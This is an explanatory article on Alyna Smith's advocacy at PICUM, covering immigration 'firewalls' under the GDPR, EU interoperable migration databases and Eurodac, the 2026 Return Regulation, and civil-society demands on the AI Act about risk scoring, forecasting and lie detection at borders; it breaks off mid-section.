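# Alyna Smith on the EU AI Act, migrants and AI in border control

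## Alyna Smith, PICUM and the separation of public services from immigration enforcement

Alyna Smith is a Brussels-based researcher and advocate who works on technology, migration and justice. For several years she led the digital rights work of PICUM, the Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants, a network of civil society organisations that defends people living in Europe without a valid residence status. There she campaigned on the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, the general law on AI adopted in 2024, and on what it should let governments do to migrants. Her views on the Act grew out of an older dispute about whether hospitals, schools and welfare offices should tell immigration authorities who has used them.

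In *‘For some of us, it was always like this’*, Smith (2026) describes moving from Jamaica to Canada as a pre-schooler and going to school in Chatham, a small manufacturing city in southwestern Ontario. She has a background in the life sciences, philosophy and law. She was an advocacy officer at PICUM when the network began to use data protection law, and later became deputy director. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Supervisory Board* page, she also sits on the supervisory board of Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit investigative newsroom, and is vice-president of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's board members act as individuals, according to its *Board* page, so EDRi's positions are not necessarily hers.

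Smith no longer works for PICUM. *Vacancy Announcement Deputy Director* (2024) advertised her post in July 2024, and her successor, Anaïs Faure Atger, joined that November, according to PICUM's *Who we are* page, though Smith's own biography says she stayed in the post until the end of the year. She then became a researcher on a technology infrastructure project at the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice. Frontline organisations founded PICUM in 2001, and it now has 155 members. Other people wrote what it has published since late 2024, including its criticism of a new Swedish law discussed below.

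Her 2026 essay in the Transnational Institute's *State of Power* report is much more radical than anything PICUM wrote about data protection. She argues that the EU's migration policy has elements of fascist politics, and that officials hide them behind the language of efficiency and security. She does not want activists to "join the reformists in tinkering". The essay is a polemic, and its claims about motive are hard to test, though its claims about law are easier to check. One legal claim, which goes back to her years at PICUM, is that the EU wrote strong privacy rights for everybody and then built its migration databases as if those rights did not apply.

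Smith's work is easier to follow with some knowledge of how the EU makes laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, each settle a position on it. Their negotiators then agree on a common text, which becomes law once both institutions adopt it. A regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive sets requirements that each state writes into its own law. For example, the Commission proposed the Return Regulation, the EU's new law on deportation, on 11 March 2025. The Council took its position on 8 December, and Parliament adopted the finished text on 17 June 2026 by 418 votes to 218. Majcher (2026) calls this pace exceptionally rapid in *The Regulation of Shame*. The Council gave final approval on 1 October, as the Council of the EU's *Council adopts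 new rules on return* (2026) reports. A campaign can win over Parliament and still lose much of what it gained when the two institutions negotiate. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition*, Smith, speaking for the coalition on migration technology, was proud of Parliament's position on the AI Act but disappointed by the final text.

### The firewall and the GDPR

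Migrants' rights groups use the word "firewall" for a legal, technical and organisational separation between public services and immigration enforcement. Under a firewall, the law forbids a clinic to pass on patients' details, immigration officers have no access to its records, and its care staff do not police residence status. The opposite is a reporting obligation, which requires public bodies to tell the authorities about undocumented people they meet. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Alyna Smith, PICUM*, Smith called PICUM's long campaign for firewalls its "entry point into digital rights".

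The case for firewalls is that people who could lose their home, job and family if an official reported them to the immigration authorities have reason to avoid officials, even if most would never report them. Smith made this argument to the press during the 2020 lockdowns, when PICUM published a study of ten European countries. It found that five of them (Belgium, Germany, Poland, Switzerland and the UK) failed to protect undocumented victims of domestic violence with secure residence permits. Women facing abuse at home were less able to get protection, she said, because they feared detention and deportation if they sought help, and an abuser who knows this can use it to threaten them.

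The Council of Europe's anti-racism commission called for firewalls in 2016, and the UN committee on economic and social rights asked in 2017 for strict walls between health staff and law enforcement. But governments can ignore these recommendations with few consequences. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gave campaigners a firmer basis because it binds public authorities and service providers. It also protects everyone, whatever their nationality or residence status. Smith recalled that PICUM began looking at data protection before the EU adopted the GDPR, to see whether privacy rules could strengthen social rights.

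PICUM set out the resulting argument in two short briefings, whose most recent figures date from 2019. They were published under PICUM's name, not Smith's, but are part of the programme she built. *Data Protection and the “Firewall”* covers health care, and *Data Protection and the Firewall* covers victims and witnesses of crime. PICUM begins both by conceding that states may enforce their immigration laws, then argues that enforcement must not come at the expense of states' duties to protect fundamental rights.

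The argument rests mainly on the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation. Whoever collects personal data must do so for a specified, explicit and legitimate purpose, and may not process the data further in a way incompatible with that purpose. A clinic records a patient's name and address to provide treatment. Sending those details to the immigration police serves a different purpose and may do the patient great harm. PICUM interprets the rule to mean that such a transfer will "generally be incompatible" with the original purpose.

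Data minimisation applies earlier, when an official decides what to ask. Personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. A doctor does not usually need to know whether a patient has a residence permit, and so should not record it, which also means the information cannot leak from the patient's file. PICUM acknowledges one difficult case, in which an office has to know a person's status to decide whether the state will reimburse the cost of treatment. The office may then ask, and only purpose limitation prevents it from passing the answer to the immigration authorities.

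The GDPR also gives extra protection to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. Authorities should generally process such data only with the person's consent or, exceptionally, for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law. PICUM counts residence status as sensitive data in its briefing on crime but not in its briefing on health. The health briefing is closer to the law, since the GDPR's list of special categories doesn't include residence status. A note that someone has no permit therefore gets only ordinary protection, unless it also reveals sensitive information, such as a medical condition.

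None of these rules is absolute. A government may depart from them by legislation if the law meets certain conditions. According to PICUM's summary, the law must respect the fundamental rights of the people it affects and serve a specific and pressing social need, such as national security, the prosecution of crime or another important public objective. It must also be clear and precise enough for those people to foresee its effects, and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. PICUM sees "a strong case" that immigration enforcement which interferes with essential services is unlikely to meet these conditions.

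Britain's Data Protection Act of 2018 allowed the government and others to set aside data protection rules that got in the way of "effective immigration control". PICUM and about ten other organisations complained to the European Commission. In PICUM's announcement, *Advocates bring first GDPR complaint to EU against UK data protection law*, Smith objected that the exemption gave public and private actors wide discretion to use people's data without their knowledge and with almost no accountability, for vague and broad goals. Her objections correspond closely to the requirements of foreseeability and proportionality, and they don't depend on denying that Britain could control immigration.

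PICUM is noticeably less sure about data held by the police. In its health briefing, it says the GDPR "in most cases" forbids sharing data with immigration authorities for enforcement. In its briefing on crime, it says the GDPR "arguably restricts" such sharing, and that using a victim's complaint against the victim "will likely be incompatible" with the complaint's purpose. PICUM also finds the firewall expressed in Article 1 of the Victims' Directive, the EU law on the rights of victims of crime. That is a generous reading, because the article bars discrimination on grounds of residence status but contains no rule about passing on data.

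There are good reasons for the caution. Statewatch's *Data protection handbook* (2026) explains that the GDPR is the default law in migration and asylum matters, but a separate Law Enforcement Directive governs data that authorities process for police purposes. That directive also contains purpose limitation. EDRi's *Deported for reporting a crime* (2024) points to a further difficulty. The Return Directive of 2008 requires states to issue a return decision to any undocumented person, with exceptions for asylum and humanitarian cases, and does not specify that this duty falls only on immigration authorities. A police officer taking a statement from an undocumented victim could therefore read it as an instruction to act. EDRi argues that data protection should take precedence because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data and outranks both laws. EDRi may well be right,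 but a victim deciding whether to report a crime can hardly rely on that argument.

EDRi wanted the directive's replacement to contain an explicit firewall for people who report crimes. Critics saw the Commission's 2025 proposal as a step in the opposite direction. Statewatch's joint letter *EU proposed deportation law fuels far right narratives* objected that four of the proposal's articles would let law enforcement agencies reuse data collected for deportation, including health data and criminal records, and let data flow the other way as well. This objection was to the proposal and does not necessarily apply to the regulation that the EU adopted in October 2026.

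### A patient at the welfare office

Germany is the hardest case for the argument because the duty to report is written into statute. Suppose an undocumented man there needs an operation that can wait a few weeks. By law he has the same right to limited medical care as an asylum seeker, but the social welfare office covers the cost, so he has to apply there. His entitlement depends on his immigration status, so the office has to establish it and learns that he has no permit. Section 87 of the Residence Act then obliges the office to notify the immigration authorities or the police, which exposes him to deportation.

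Most people in his position expect this, so in practice, according to PICUM's *Reporting obligations and ‘firewalls’*, undocumented people in Germany get emergency care and little else. Section 87 exempts schools and other educational and care establishments. Exemptions for medical professionals may not cover administrative staff at the same hospital.

The GDPR's minimisation principle does not help the man, because the office needs to know his status. Purpose limitation would help if a clerk had chosen to tip off the police, but parliament has ordered the transfer, so the question is whether it meets the test for exceptions. Germany can probably satisfy parts of that test. Section 87 is clear and foreseeable, since its predecessor dates from 1990, and immigration control is at least a plausible public objective. Necessity is harder to show. A duty that keeps people away from the welfare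 office will produce few reports from it and leave illnesses untreated. That is a reasonable inference, not a measured result, but the state should have to show that the interference is necessary.

German campaigners have tried for years to get the reporting duty removed from the law, without success. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties organisation, complained to the European Commission in 2021 with more than 30 other groups, alleging a breach of the Charter and of EU data protection law, and renewed the complaint in 2024. The German government also promised in 2021 to remove the duty. PICUM reports little progress since, and in 2023 the UN committee on discrimination against women was concerned that Germany did not really intend to act.

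### How common reporting is

Nobody has comprehensively mapped reporting obligations across Europe. The best figure concerns labour inspectors, who check wages and working conditions. According to PICUM, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency looked at 25 member states in 2021 and found that inspectorates in 20 of them report irregular migrants to the police or immigration authorities. The count combines duties set out in law or internal documents with mere practice, and it does not measure how often inspectors report anyone, but it does show that Germany is not unusual. It also suggests that, perversely, undocumented workers have more to fear from an inspection than an employer who underpays them.

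As part of the "hostile environment" it announced in 2012, the British government arranged for immigration enforcement to use patient data from the National Health Service. It had strong political reasons to continue the sharing, but suspended it in 2018 in response to warnings from MPs, doctors' groups and health charities that patients were avoiding care and that people had died as a result. The warnings came from informed people, but they are weaker evidence than a study comparing attendance before and after.

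In 2026, by contrast, Sweden's parliament adopted a government proposal requiring six agencies to report undocumented people to the police when they come into contact with them: the employment service, the social insurance agency, the prison and probation service, the enforcement agency, the pensions agency and the tax agency. The police may pass the information on to the migration agency or the security service. Health care, schools and social services are exempt. Opposition within the health service may have contributed to these exemptions, since more than 4,000 health workers had pledged in 2022 to refuse to report their patients. PICUM, writing after Smith's departure, doubts that the exemptions effectively protect people who use those services. A frightened person may not know which offices report and may avoid them all.

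Firewalls exist elsewhere, mostly for one service at a time. The Flemish education administration told schools in 2003 not to report undocumented children. The Netherlands has had a "free in, free out" policy since 2015, which lets undocumented people report abuse to the police and then leave freely, although EDRi notes that it lacks accompanying support services. In Spain, people can register at the town hall to get health care and schooling, with a strict barrier against using their data for immigration control. Doctors in Italy campaigned in 2009 under the slogan that they were "not spies", and the final bill left out the government's plan to make them report patients. Professionals' refusal to cooperate seems to have helped firewalls at least as much as legal argument has.

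### The case against firewalls

A state that may decide who lives on its territory must presumably be able to enforce that decision. From an interior ministry's point of view, a firewall requires one public office to withhold from another that somebody is breaking the law, while governments are under heavy pressure over how few people leave. When the Council approved the Return Regulation, the Irish justice minister Jim O'Callaghan said that around two in three people whom EU states order to leave do not go, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU fast-tracks return rules amid sharp rise in migration expulsions* (2026).

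The figure is weaker evidence against firewalls than it looks, because it counts people who already have an order to leave, and the authorities have therefore found them at least once. When a welfare office reports a patient, it mostly brings a new person to the authorities' attention. Reporting could still help to trace people who disappeared after receiving an order, so the ministry's point has some force, but neither side has produced figures that would settle how much.

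The political theorist Lukas Schmid shares the values behind firewalls but argues that they conflict with regularisation, meaning programmes that grant undocumented migrants legal status. People who want to protect these migrants usually support both policies. Regularisation is conditional, and Schmid argues that it survives politically only if the state can remove those who fail to qualify. Firewalls, he says, create a "social fog" that makes people harder to find and remove. So the more a country has of one policy, the harder it becomes to sustain the other. He proposes making regularisation continuous and its conditions minimal, so that fewer people are left to remove.

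Ellermann, in *Do firewalls create social fog?*, likes that proposal but denies that the dilemma exists, because Schmid's reasoning wrongly assumes that migrants behave the same way with or without a firewall. Ellermann's main evidence comes from the Netherlands, where the Linkage Act of 1998 shut undocumented people out of social security, housing, welfare and medical care. Research by Godfried Engbersen and Dennis Broeders found that they moved into informal work, bought false papers, and destroyed proof of their identity so that the state could not deport them even if it caught them. Taking protection away had increased the social fog. People who can safely send a child to school or see a doctor have less need to live in hiding.

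This is a good reply to the claim that firewalls obstruct enforcement, though the Dutch case is not a perfect fit. The Linkage Act mainly took services away, whereas a reporting duty like Germany's leaves people entitled to services but makes using them risky. Both probably drive people underground in much the same way, but the study is mainly evidence about exclusion and applies to data-sharing only by extension. Greater visibility also doesn't help the immigration police much if a firewall stops them from using the information that schools and clinics hold. Ellermann has shown that removing firewalls can backfire, which is enough to cast doubt on Schmid's dilemma, but not that firewalls and an effective deportation policy support each other.

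PICUM's briefings accept the state's right to enforce its immigration law and ask for limits on the means, and Ellermann too argues within the existing political order. In her 2026 essay, Smith attacks the deportation system itself and argues that official concern about low return rates makes cruelty sound like administration. Anyone who agrees with her has no need to prove that firewalls are compatible with efficient removal. The narrower case for firewalls in healthcare and welfare services does not depend on accepting her view of deportation.

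## The EU's linked migration databases and the expansion of Eurodac

Smith's sharpest criticism of the EU's record on privacy concerns its databases for borders, visas, asylum and policing. In May 2019 the EU adopted two regulations on "interoperability", which link six of these databases so that officials can search them together.

Three of the six databases were already running. The Schengen Information System holds police and border alerts, including entry bans and orders to leave. The Visa Information System holds visa applications, and Eurodac holds the fingerprints of asylum seekers and of people caught crossing a border irregularly. The EU was still building the other three. The Entry/Exit System records non-EU travellers at the external border and detects those who overstay. ETIAS is to screen travellers who don't need a visa, and ECRIS-TCN is to show which member state holds a non-EU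 national's criminal record.

*Regulation (EU) 2019/817* (2019) created four shared components. The European search portal sends an official's single query to every database the official may consult, and to the records of the police agencies Europol and Interpol. The shared biometric matching service stores templates, which are mathematical representations of fingerprints and faces, and compares them across the databases. The Common Identity Repository keeps a file on each person registered in any of the databases except the Schengen Information System, containing their name, date of birth, nationality, travel document and biometric data. It can hold 300 million records.

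The fourth component, the multiple-identity detector, looks for people who appear under more than one name. Suppose a woman has an old visa file in her maiden name and a new border file in her married name. Her face matches but her name does not, so the software creates a yellow link and an official has to examine both files. The official turns the link white if she has a lawful reason for the difference, red after concluding that she is using a false identity, or green if the files belong to two different people. A red link cannot by itself have legal consequences, and the authority must normally tell the person about it. But women who have changed their names, people with common surnames and people with two passports will get yellow links more often than most, and so will face more questioning. Jones (2019), in *Data Protection, Immigration Enforcement and Fundamental Rights*, a joint Statewatch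 and PICUM report, adds that names from non-Latin alphabets may cause the same trouble, because officials transliterate them in different ways.

### A fingerprint check in the street

Police may use the repository for identity checks only if their country has passed a law allowing it. That law must name the police authorities, set the conditions for a check and specify its purposes, which must fall within the broad aims of combating illegal immigration and maintaining a high level of security. National law must also allow officers to take fingerprints during a check.

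Suppose a country has such a law, and officers there stop a man who arrived on a visa three years ago and overstayed it. He has no papers with him, which is enough to permit a search. The regulation allows one when the police cannot identify somebody for lack of a credible document, when they doubt the person's details or documents, or when the person cannot or will not cooperate. The officers scan the man's fingerprints in his presence, the matching service finds his template, and the repository returns his name, date of birth, nationality and passport details.

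The reply does not show whether he is allowed to be in the country or which database his details came from. PICUM's *How do the new EU regulations on interoperability lead to discriminatory policing?*, a leaflet from February 2020, wrongly states that officers would see where a person's data was stored. The difference matters because an officer who saw that a record came from Eurodac would learn that the man had probably claimed asylum or crossed a border irregularly.

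Still, a person's name is usually enough for the officers to continue. They can look the person up in the Schengen Information System, where they may find an order to leave, or hand them over to immigration officials who have access to their visa record. The regulation permits the search "solely for the purpose of identifying a person", but national law may make illegal immigration the reason for identifying people. An identity check can therefore lead directly to deportation.

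A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. PICUM's leaflet gives the hypothetical example of Yassine, an EU citizen who is stopped on his way to a football match with only his driving licence. He isn't in the repository, so the police assume that he is undocumented and keep him at the station for several hours. The example doesn't show how often this happens, but Jones also expects officers to treat absence from the repository as suspicious. That would be a bad inference, because the repository contains hardly any EU citizens, but it is an easy one to make about somebody who looks foreign.

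The safeguards against discrimination are weak when officers choose whom to stop. National laws must "take into account the need to avoid any discrimination" against non-EU nationals, and the regulation forbids discrimination in data processing. But as Jones points out, officers make that choice before processing any data, and a large searchable database may encourage more stops.

Investigators of terrorism and other serious crime follow a different procedure. If they have reasonable grounds in a specific case, they may ask whether the repository holds data on a particular person, and the reply names the database. They must then request the full file under that database's own rules. Some of those rules required police to search criminal databases before searching records on travellers or asylum seekers. Jones doubted that this order would survive once police could quickly find out that a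 file existed. He seems to have been right about the direction of policy, since a stated aim of the 2024 Eurodac law is "broader and simpler access" for law enforcement.

### Smith's objection

Smith and LeVoy, her colleague at PICUM, argued in an article that the interoperability regulations and the GDPR were "profoundly incoherent and contradictory". The GDPR protects everyone, while the regulations pool foreigners' data for uses that nobody had mentioned when authorities collected it. Smith repeated the point in her European AI & Society Fund interview, saying that the regulations came "barely one year" after the GDPR came into force. That chronology is more accurate than the article's, which places the two adoptions a year apart. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and began to apply it in May 2018.

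The timing makes the contrast striking but does not settle whether the regulations are unlawful. Purpose limitation has exceptions, and the EU amended the laws behind the older databases to give them new purposes, so the legal question is whether those purposes are necessary and proportionate. Jones's more detailed argument compares the interoperability rules with a directive that made telecoms companies retain data about everybody's calls and emails. The EU's Court of Justice annulled that directive in 2014, partly because it left each member state to decide when the authorities could see the data. Jones argues that the interoperability rules have the same defect. They set out five loosely worded situations and two very broad aims, and leave the rest to national law. The comparison is imperfect, as Jones partly concedes, because the repository covers far fewer people and a street check reveals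 much less about somebody than a record of their phone calls does. But the objection to unclear limits applies to a database of any size.

Smith and LeVoy also object to merging immigration control with crime control. They regard irregular residence as essentially an administrative matter and think a shared system treats it as a form of criminality. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, proposed letting police search the repository on security grounds only where they can search registers of citizens for the same purpose and under equivalent conditions. Otherwise, the Supervisor said, the law would presume that foreigners are a security threat. The final regulations do not impose that condition.

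Smith also said in the interview that combining the two aims in one law makes it easier for policymakers to exempt migrants from ordinary protections and harder for campaigners to fight the exemptions. Her other example was the AI Act's treatment of the same databases. Two examples can't establish a general tendency, but the mechanism is believable, because courts accept public security as a legitimate reason to limit rights and most of the people affected can't vote in the countries that limit theirs.

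EU officials replied that interoperability gives nobody access to data they could not already see. This is true of the search portal, which shows officials only the records they are entitled to see. The claim is hard to reconcile with the street check, in which police can see identity data from the visa and asylum databases under a power that the regulation itself creates. According to Jones, the European Commission argued in 2010 that a single overarching EU information system would be a "gross and illegitimate restriction" of privacy. The repository is such a system for identity data, though details such as visa decisions and travel dates stay in the separate databases.

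Smith and LeVoy predicted that the new systems would deter people from seeking help more than from living and working in Europe. This prediction extends the argument for firewalls from a single clinic's records to a network of databases. It is plausible, but they offered no measurements to support it, and the systems were not yet running when they wrote.

### The new Eurodac

When Eurodac started in 2003, its only purpose was to show which country had to examine an asylum claim. A reform in 2013 let the police search it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024) now gives it ten purposes, including controlling irregular immigration, protecting children, supporting law enforcement and producing statistics. The regulation is part of the Pact on Migration and Asylum, a package of laws that the EU adopted in May 2024 and began to apply in June 2026.

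Ferraris and Celoria, in *Eurodac Unmasked*, describe the earlier system, which held about 7.5 million sets of fingerprints at the end of 2023. The main changes are these:

| | Old Eurodac | New Eurodac |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 14 | 6 |
| Biometric data | Fingerprints | Fingerprints and facial image |
| Storage for asylum applicants | 10 years | 10 years |
| Storage for people caught crossing a border irregularly | 18 months | 5 years |
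| Storage for people found staying irregularly | None (comparison only) | 5 years |

The change for people found staying irregularly matters most to PICUM's members. Previously, authorities could compare such a person's fingerprints with the database but could not store them there. Now they must record every such encounter, including the person's name and, if available, a colour copy of a passport or identity card. The database also covers people rescued at sea and people resettled from abroad, and will later cover those with temporary protection, except Ukrainians under the current scheme. It links all of a person's records in a sequence. Authorities must erase the data when the person becomes a citizen of a member state.

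Officials can also add a security flag to a person's record. In the European AI & Society Fund's joint interview with the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, Chloé Berthélémy of EDRi said that the flags would rest on "arbitrary security assessments" and that the database would treat people as criminal suspects by default. Smith spoke about the wider Pact rather than Eurodac. She said the Pact wrote into law practices that some governments had been trying out for years, including fast border procedures that override procedural safeguards and the "de facto detention" of people during screening in high-tech, prison-like facilities such as those in Greece.

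Berthélémy's word "arbitrary" is too strong for the final text. An official may record a flag only if the person is violent or unlawfully armed, or if there are clear indications of involvement in terrorism or in an offence on the EU's arrest warrant list. A flag does not replace the individual examination of an asylum claim, and the authorities should erase it if an investigation finds insufficient grounds. But "clear indications" require much less evidence than a conviction, and the arrest warrant list is long. It includes helping others enter a country without permission, so an asylum seeker whom the police suspect of steering a migrant boat could get a flag. Ferraris and Celoria are right that the categories leave officials a lot of discretion.

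The new Eurodac began operating on 12 June 2026, the day the Pact began to apply. Biometric Update's *EU rolls out new Eurodac system with facial biometrics, interoperability* reported that a technical fault during a scheduled update disrupted service in several member states. An EU spokesperson said glitches on the first day of a new system were normal. Eurodac could already work with the search portal, the repository and the matching service, but the EU's IT agency was still connecting it to the multiple-identity detector.

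### Testing the official reasons

The EU says fingerprinting six-year-olds helps to trace the relatives of children travelling alone and to recognise missing children who turn up in another country. About 80 lawyers, academics and caseworkers rejected this in an open letter, EDRi's *Legal experts representing and defending migrants’ rights call on EU legislators* (2024), saying there was no evidence that biometrics protect children in the EU. The EU's reasoning is plausible, since a fingerprint taken in Italy could identify a missing child in Germany, but the passage of the regulation that justifies the lower age gives no figures on how often this would help.

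Another reason for doubt is that a child's record is not used only for child protection. Authorities must register children found staying irregularly from the age of six, and one declared aim of registering people found staying irregularly is to make it easier to return them. The regulation restricts the use of data against children under 14 in criminal investigations. It also bans force against minors who refuse to give fingerprints, but allows "a proportionate degree of coercion" as a last resort. An official and a frightened child might find it hard to tell the difference between the two.

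The argument about onward movement is stronger. Someone who registers in one country and travels to another will often produce a match, which shows where the first claim was made and stops officials from counting one person as two applicants. The match may not lead to more deportations, because the country of origin still has to take the person back, and some countries do not reliably do so, as noted in the regulation. The legal experts also object that the longer storage periods rest on no solid evidence. The regulation does justify the five-year period only briefly, as necessary for monitoring movements and enforcing returns, and does not show why 18 months was too short.

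Critics fear that governments will also use statistics from Eurodac to stop people before they can claim asylum. Statewatch's *Europe’s (digital) borders must fall*, a joint statement by 110 organisations including PICUM, predicted that the statistics would make illegal pushbacks easier. In a pushback, border forces drive people back without examining their claims. The regulation makes the statistics anonymous and forbids refusing someone entry on the basis of the statistics alone. These rules protect an individual at a border post, but a government could still use the statistics to decide where to send patrols.

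The Commission argued that keeping the databases separate indirectly protects people who commit identity fraud. Jones accepted that this might be true, but found no evidence that such fraud was common enough to justify checking each new file against everyone already on record. Fingerprints are a good way to discover that one person has used two names, but without an estimate of how many people do so dishonestly, nobody can tell whether the benefit justifies the extra questioning of people with innocent discrepancies in their records.

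The 110 organisations also called facial recognition error-prone, and the legal experts expected many wrong identifications in a database of this size. The regulation partly addresses this by giving priority to fingerprints, allowing a comparison by face alone only when fingerprints are impossible to take, and calling for a trained expert to check any resulting match. It is less reassuring about cases where the expert is also wrong, since the misidentified person may have to challenge a record made years earlier in another country.

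### New powers in 2026

Five days after the new Eurodac started, Parliament approved the Return Regulation, the deportation law described earlier. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, which opposed it, set out the law's digital powers in EDRi's *What you need to know about the EU’s new digital deportation regime* (2026). The coalition says Article 23a lets national authorities search homes and other "relevant premises", take biometric data by force as a last resort, and seize phones and other belongings. It also says the law does not require independent judicial control of raids in every member state.

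PICUM's *European Parliament endorses far-right-backed deportation agenda*, written before the final negotiations, also reports that the Council wanted an article on home raids. Both groups campaigned against the law, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The coalition's claim that officers may seize "literally anything from anyone" is best read as a warning about how they might use the power. Whether its point about judges holds depends on the article's exact wording and on national law, since some constitutions require a warrant to enter a home.

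If the coalition's account is correct, the seizure of phones is a greater change than compulsory fingerprinting, because Eurodac already allowed countries to use coercion to take fingerprints. A phone may contain years of private messages, most of them irrelevant to anyone's right of residence. The coalition notes that Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the migration office's routine searches of asylum seekers' phones without specific cause. That ruling suggests courts could limit how authorities use the new power, even if they leave it in place.

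On 27 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new mandate for Frontex, the EU's border agency. Protect Not Surveil's *EU transforms Frontex into a high-tech deportation command centre* (2026) says that the agency's budget would almost double, to nearly €12 billion for 2028–2034. Frontex would collect national data to predict how many deportations states will need to carry out, monitor social media for migration trends, and test and buy new technology, including AI tools. Europol would be able to consult personal data that Frontex collects. The coalition published this criticism and its article on the Return Regulation after Smith had left PICUM, and neither carries her name.

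In its comments on Frontex, the coalition says the Commission has proposed a centre for coordinating deportations, which can be checked against the proposal. The coalition's claim that a new rapid reaction force will "likely" deport people violently is a prediction based on the agency's past. Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on the proposal, and either could change it.

The Commission published a second proposal alongside it, on managing deportation cases digitally. According to the coalition, this would automate some steps, such as entering deportation orders in the Schengen Information System. Police officers who identified a man from a fingerprint scan would then be more likely to find an order against him.

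## What Smith and the coalition asked of the AI Act

The European Commission published the first draft of the AI Act, its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), on 21 April 2021. Kilpatrick and Jones (2022) explain in *A clear and present danger*, written for Statewatch, that the draft sorted AI systems by the danger they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission wanted to ban a few uses and allow "high-risk" ones subject to a list of duties. Chatbots and some other systems would only have to make clear what they were, and the draft did not address the rest.

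It put four migration uses in the high-risk group: lie detectors and tools that read emotions; assessments of whether a traveller poses a security, health or irregular migration risk; checks on whether travel documents are genuine; and software that helps officials decide asylum, visa and residence applications. Suppliers would have to manage risks, check their data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and register the system in an EU database. Authorities using a system would have much lighter duties, mainly to follow the supplier's instructions and report serious faults.

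The list left out migration forecasting, border surveillance, software that searches asylum seekers' phones, and the handheld scanners that police use for identity checks. None of the proposed bans dealt specifically with migration. The ban on live facial recognition in public places applied only to law enforcement and had three exceptions.

Article 83 also exempted the EU's own large databases. Smith, then still an advocacy officer, criticised this in her interview with the European AI & Society Fund. She said the Commission recognised some migration uses of AI as high-risk, but the rules wouldn't apply to the EU's own migration and asylum systems. This is slightly too broad, because the exemption covered only systems on the market before a cut-off date, and it lapsed if a later law significantly changed their design or purpose. But Kilpatrick and Jones expected the exemption to cover the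 automated profiling in ETIAS and the Visa Information System, which together are meant to screen most foreign visitors.

### From a working group to a coalition

EDRi began organising civil society groups around the AI Act in 2020, before the law was proposed. Sarah Chander, who then worked there, told the European AI & Society Fund that migration needed its own group, which they called AI migration. The group built on research by Petra Molnar of the Refugee Law Lab at York University in Canada, collected cases of harm and drafted amendments. Caterina Rodelli of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, recalled that the group was still meeting ad hoc at the end of 2021, and that some digital rights campaigners did not see migration as their issue.

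Access Now's *Uses of AI in migration and border control* (2022) contains the group's detailed amendments, which PICUM, Access Now, EDRi, Statewatch and the Migration and Technology Monitor drafted. Access Now's shorter *Joint statement* followed in December 2022. PICUM, Access Now, EDRi and the Refugee Law Lab wrote it, and more than 160 organisations signed it. The same four organisations led the launch of the #ProtectNotSurveil website on 9 February 2023, according to Access Now's *EU Negotiations On AI Systems Must #ProtectNotSurveil People On The Move*. Smith later belonged to the coalition's core group with Chander, Rodelli and Berthélémy. Neither the amendments nor the statement names her as an author, but PICUM helped write both while she worked there.

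In its December statement, the coalition called on the EU to ban certain uses of AI in migration, add others to the high-risk list, apply the Act fully to the EU's own databases, and make the authorities' use of AI easier to challenge. It wanted the high-risk list to include handheld biometric scanners, border surveillance and forecasting in general. It also wanted authorities to register the systems they use in a public database and to publish an assessment of a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. People harmed by a system would be able to get an explanation and a remedy.

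### Risk scores and forecasts

ETIAS is an example of automated risk assessment. Its screening rules are to draw on past applications, statistics on overstaying and refused entry, security information from national authorities, and warnings about epidemics. Each rule combines traits such as age range, nationality, place of residence, purpose of travel and occupation. The software compares every new application with the rules, approves those that match none, and sends the rest to officials. If young builders from a certain city have often overstayed, a 25-year-old builder from that city would get extra scrutiny despite never having broken an immigration rule.

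The coalition called such systems "inherently discriminatory" because they assess people by traits they cannot control. Its best evidence was a British tool that sorted visa applicants by nationality into green, yellow and red queues. People in the red queue waited longer and faced closer checks. The campaign group Foxglove argued that the tool's results fed back into it, so past discrimination became a reason for more. Access Now says the Home Office held that the tool "entrenched racism and bias". Kilpatrick and Jones report only that the Home Office suspended it in 2020 pending a redesign, under threat of judicial review, which does not amount to admitting bias. Foxglove's argument also applies to ETIAS, whose rules will be based partly on past refusals.

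Forecasting systems predict the movements of groups rather than individuals. The EU's asylum agency explored a tool that would learn from past migration, social media, conditions at the borders and the outcomes of asylum claims. An EU-funded project, ITFlows, had tested a first version of its EUMigraTool and was considering a full rollout when campaigners objected in an open letter, *Stop The EUMigraTool Rollout*, published by Scoop. A forecast that thousands of people will reach an island next month could lead a government to prepare beds, or to send patrol boats to turn them back. The coalition therefore wanted the Act's high-risk rules to cover all migration forecasting, and a ban on using it to "interdict, curtail and prevent migration".

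Good evidence shows that forecasting can intrude on privacy. The European Data Protection Supervisor warned that the asylum agency's monitoring of social media put people under extra surveillance merely because they were, or might become, migrants. The evidence linking forecasting to pushbacks is weaker. In PICUM's *AI Act*, a May 2023 joint statement with the Border Violence Monitoring Network, the network reported 38 testimonies since 2018, affecting 1,076 people, that describe a drone before a pushback. Drones find people who are already there, so the testimonies support the demand for rules on surveillance more than a ban on forecasting.

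In the same statement, Smith said forecasts are "often used to enable operations to push people back". In its December text, the coalition had said only that they are "potentially used" to stop movement, and neither document describes a pushback that followed from a forecast. The danger is real enough to justify high-risk rules. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because a reception centre and a coastguard can use the same forecast.

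### Lie detectors and live facial recognition

The EU spent €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project that tested an automated lie detector in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. An animated border guard asked travellers questions while software analysed their speech and tiny facial movements to calculate the probability that they were lying. A human officer would take part in the final decision. When a journalist tried the system, it produced several false positives.

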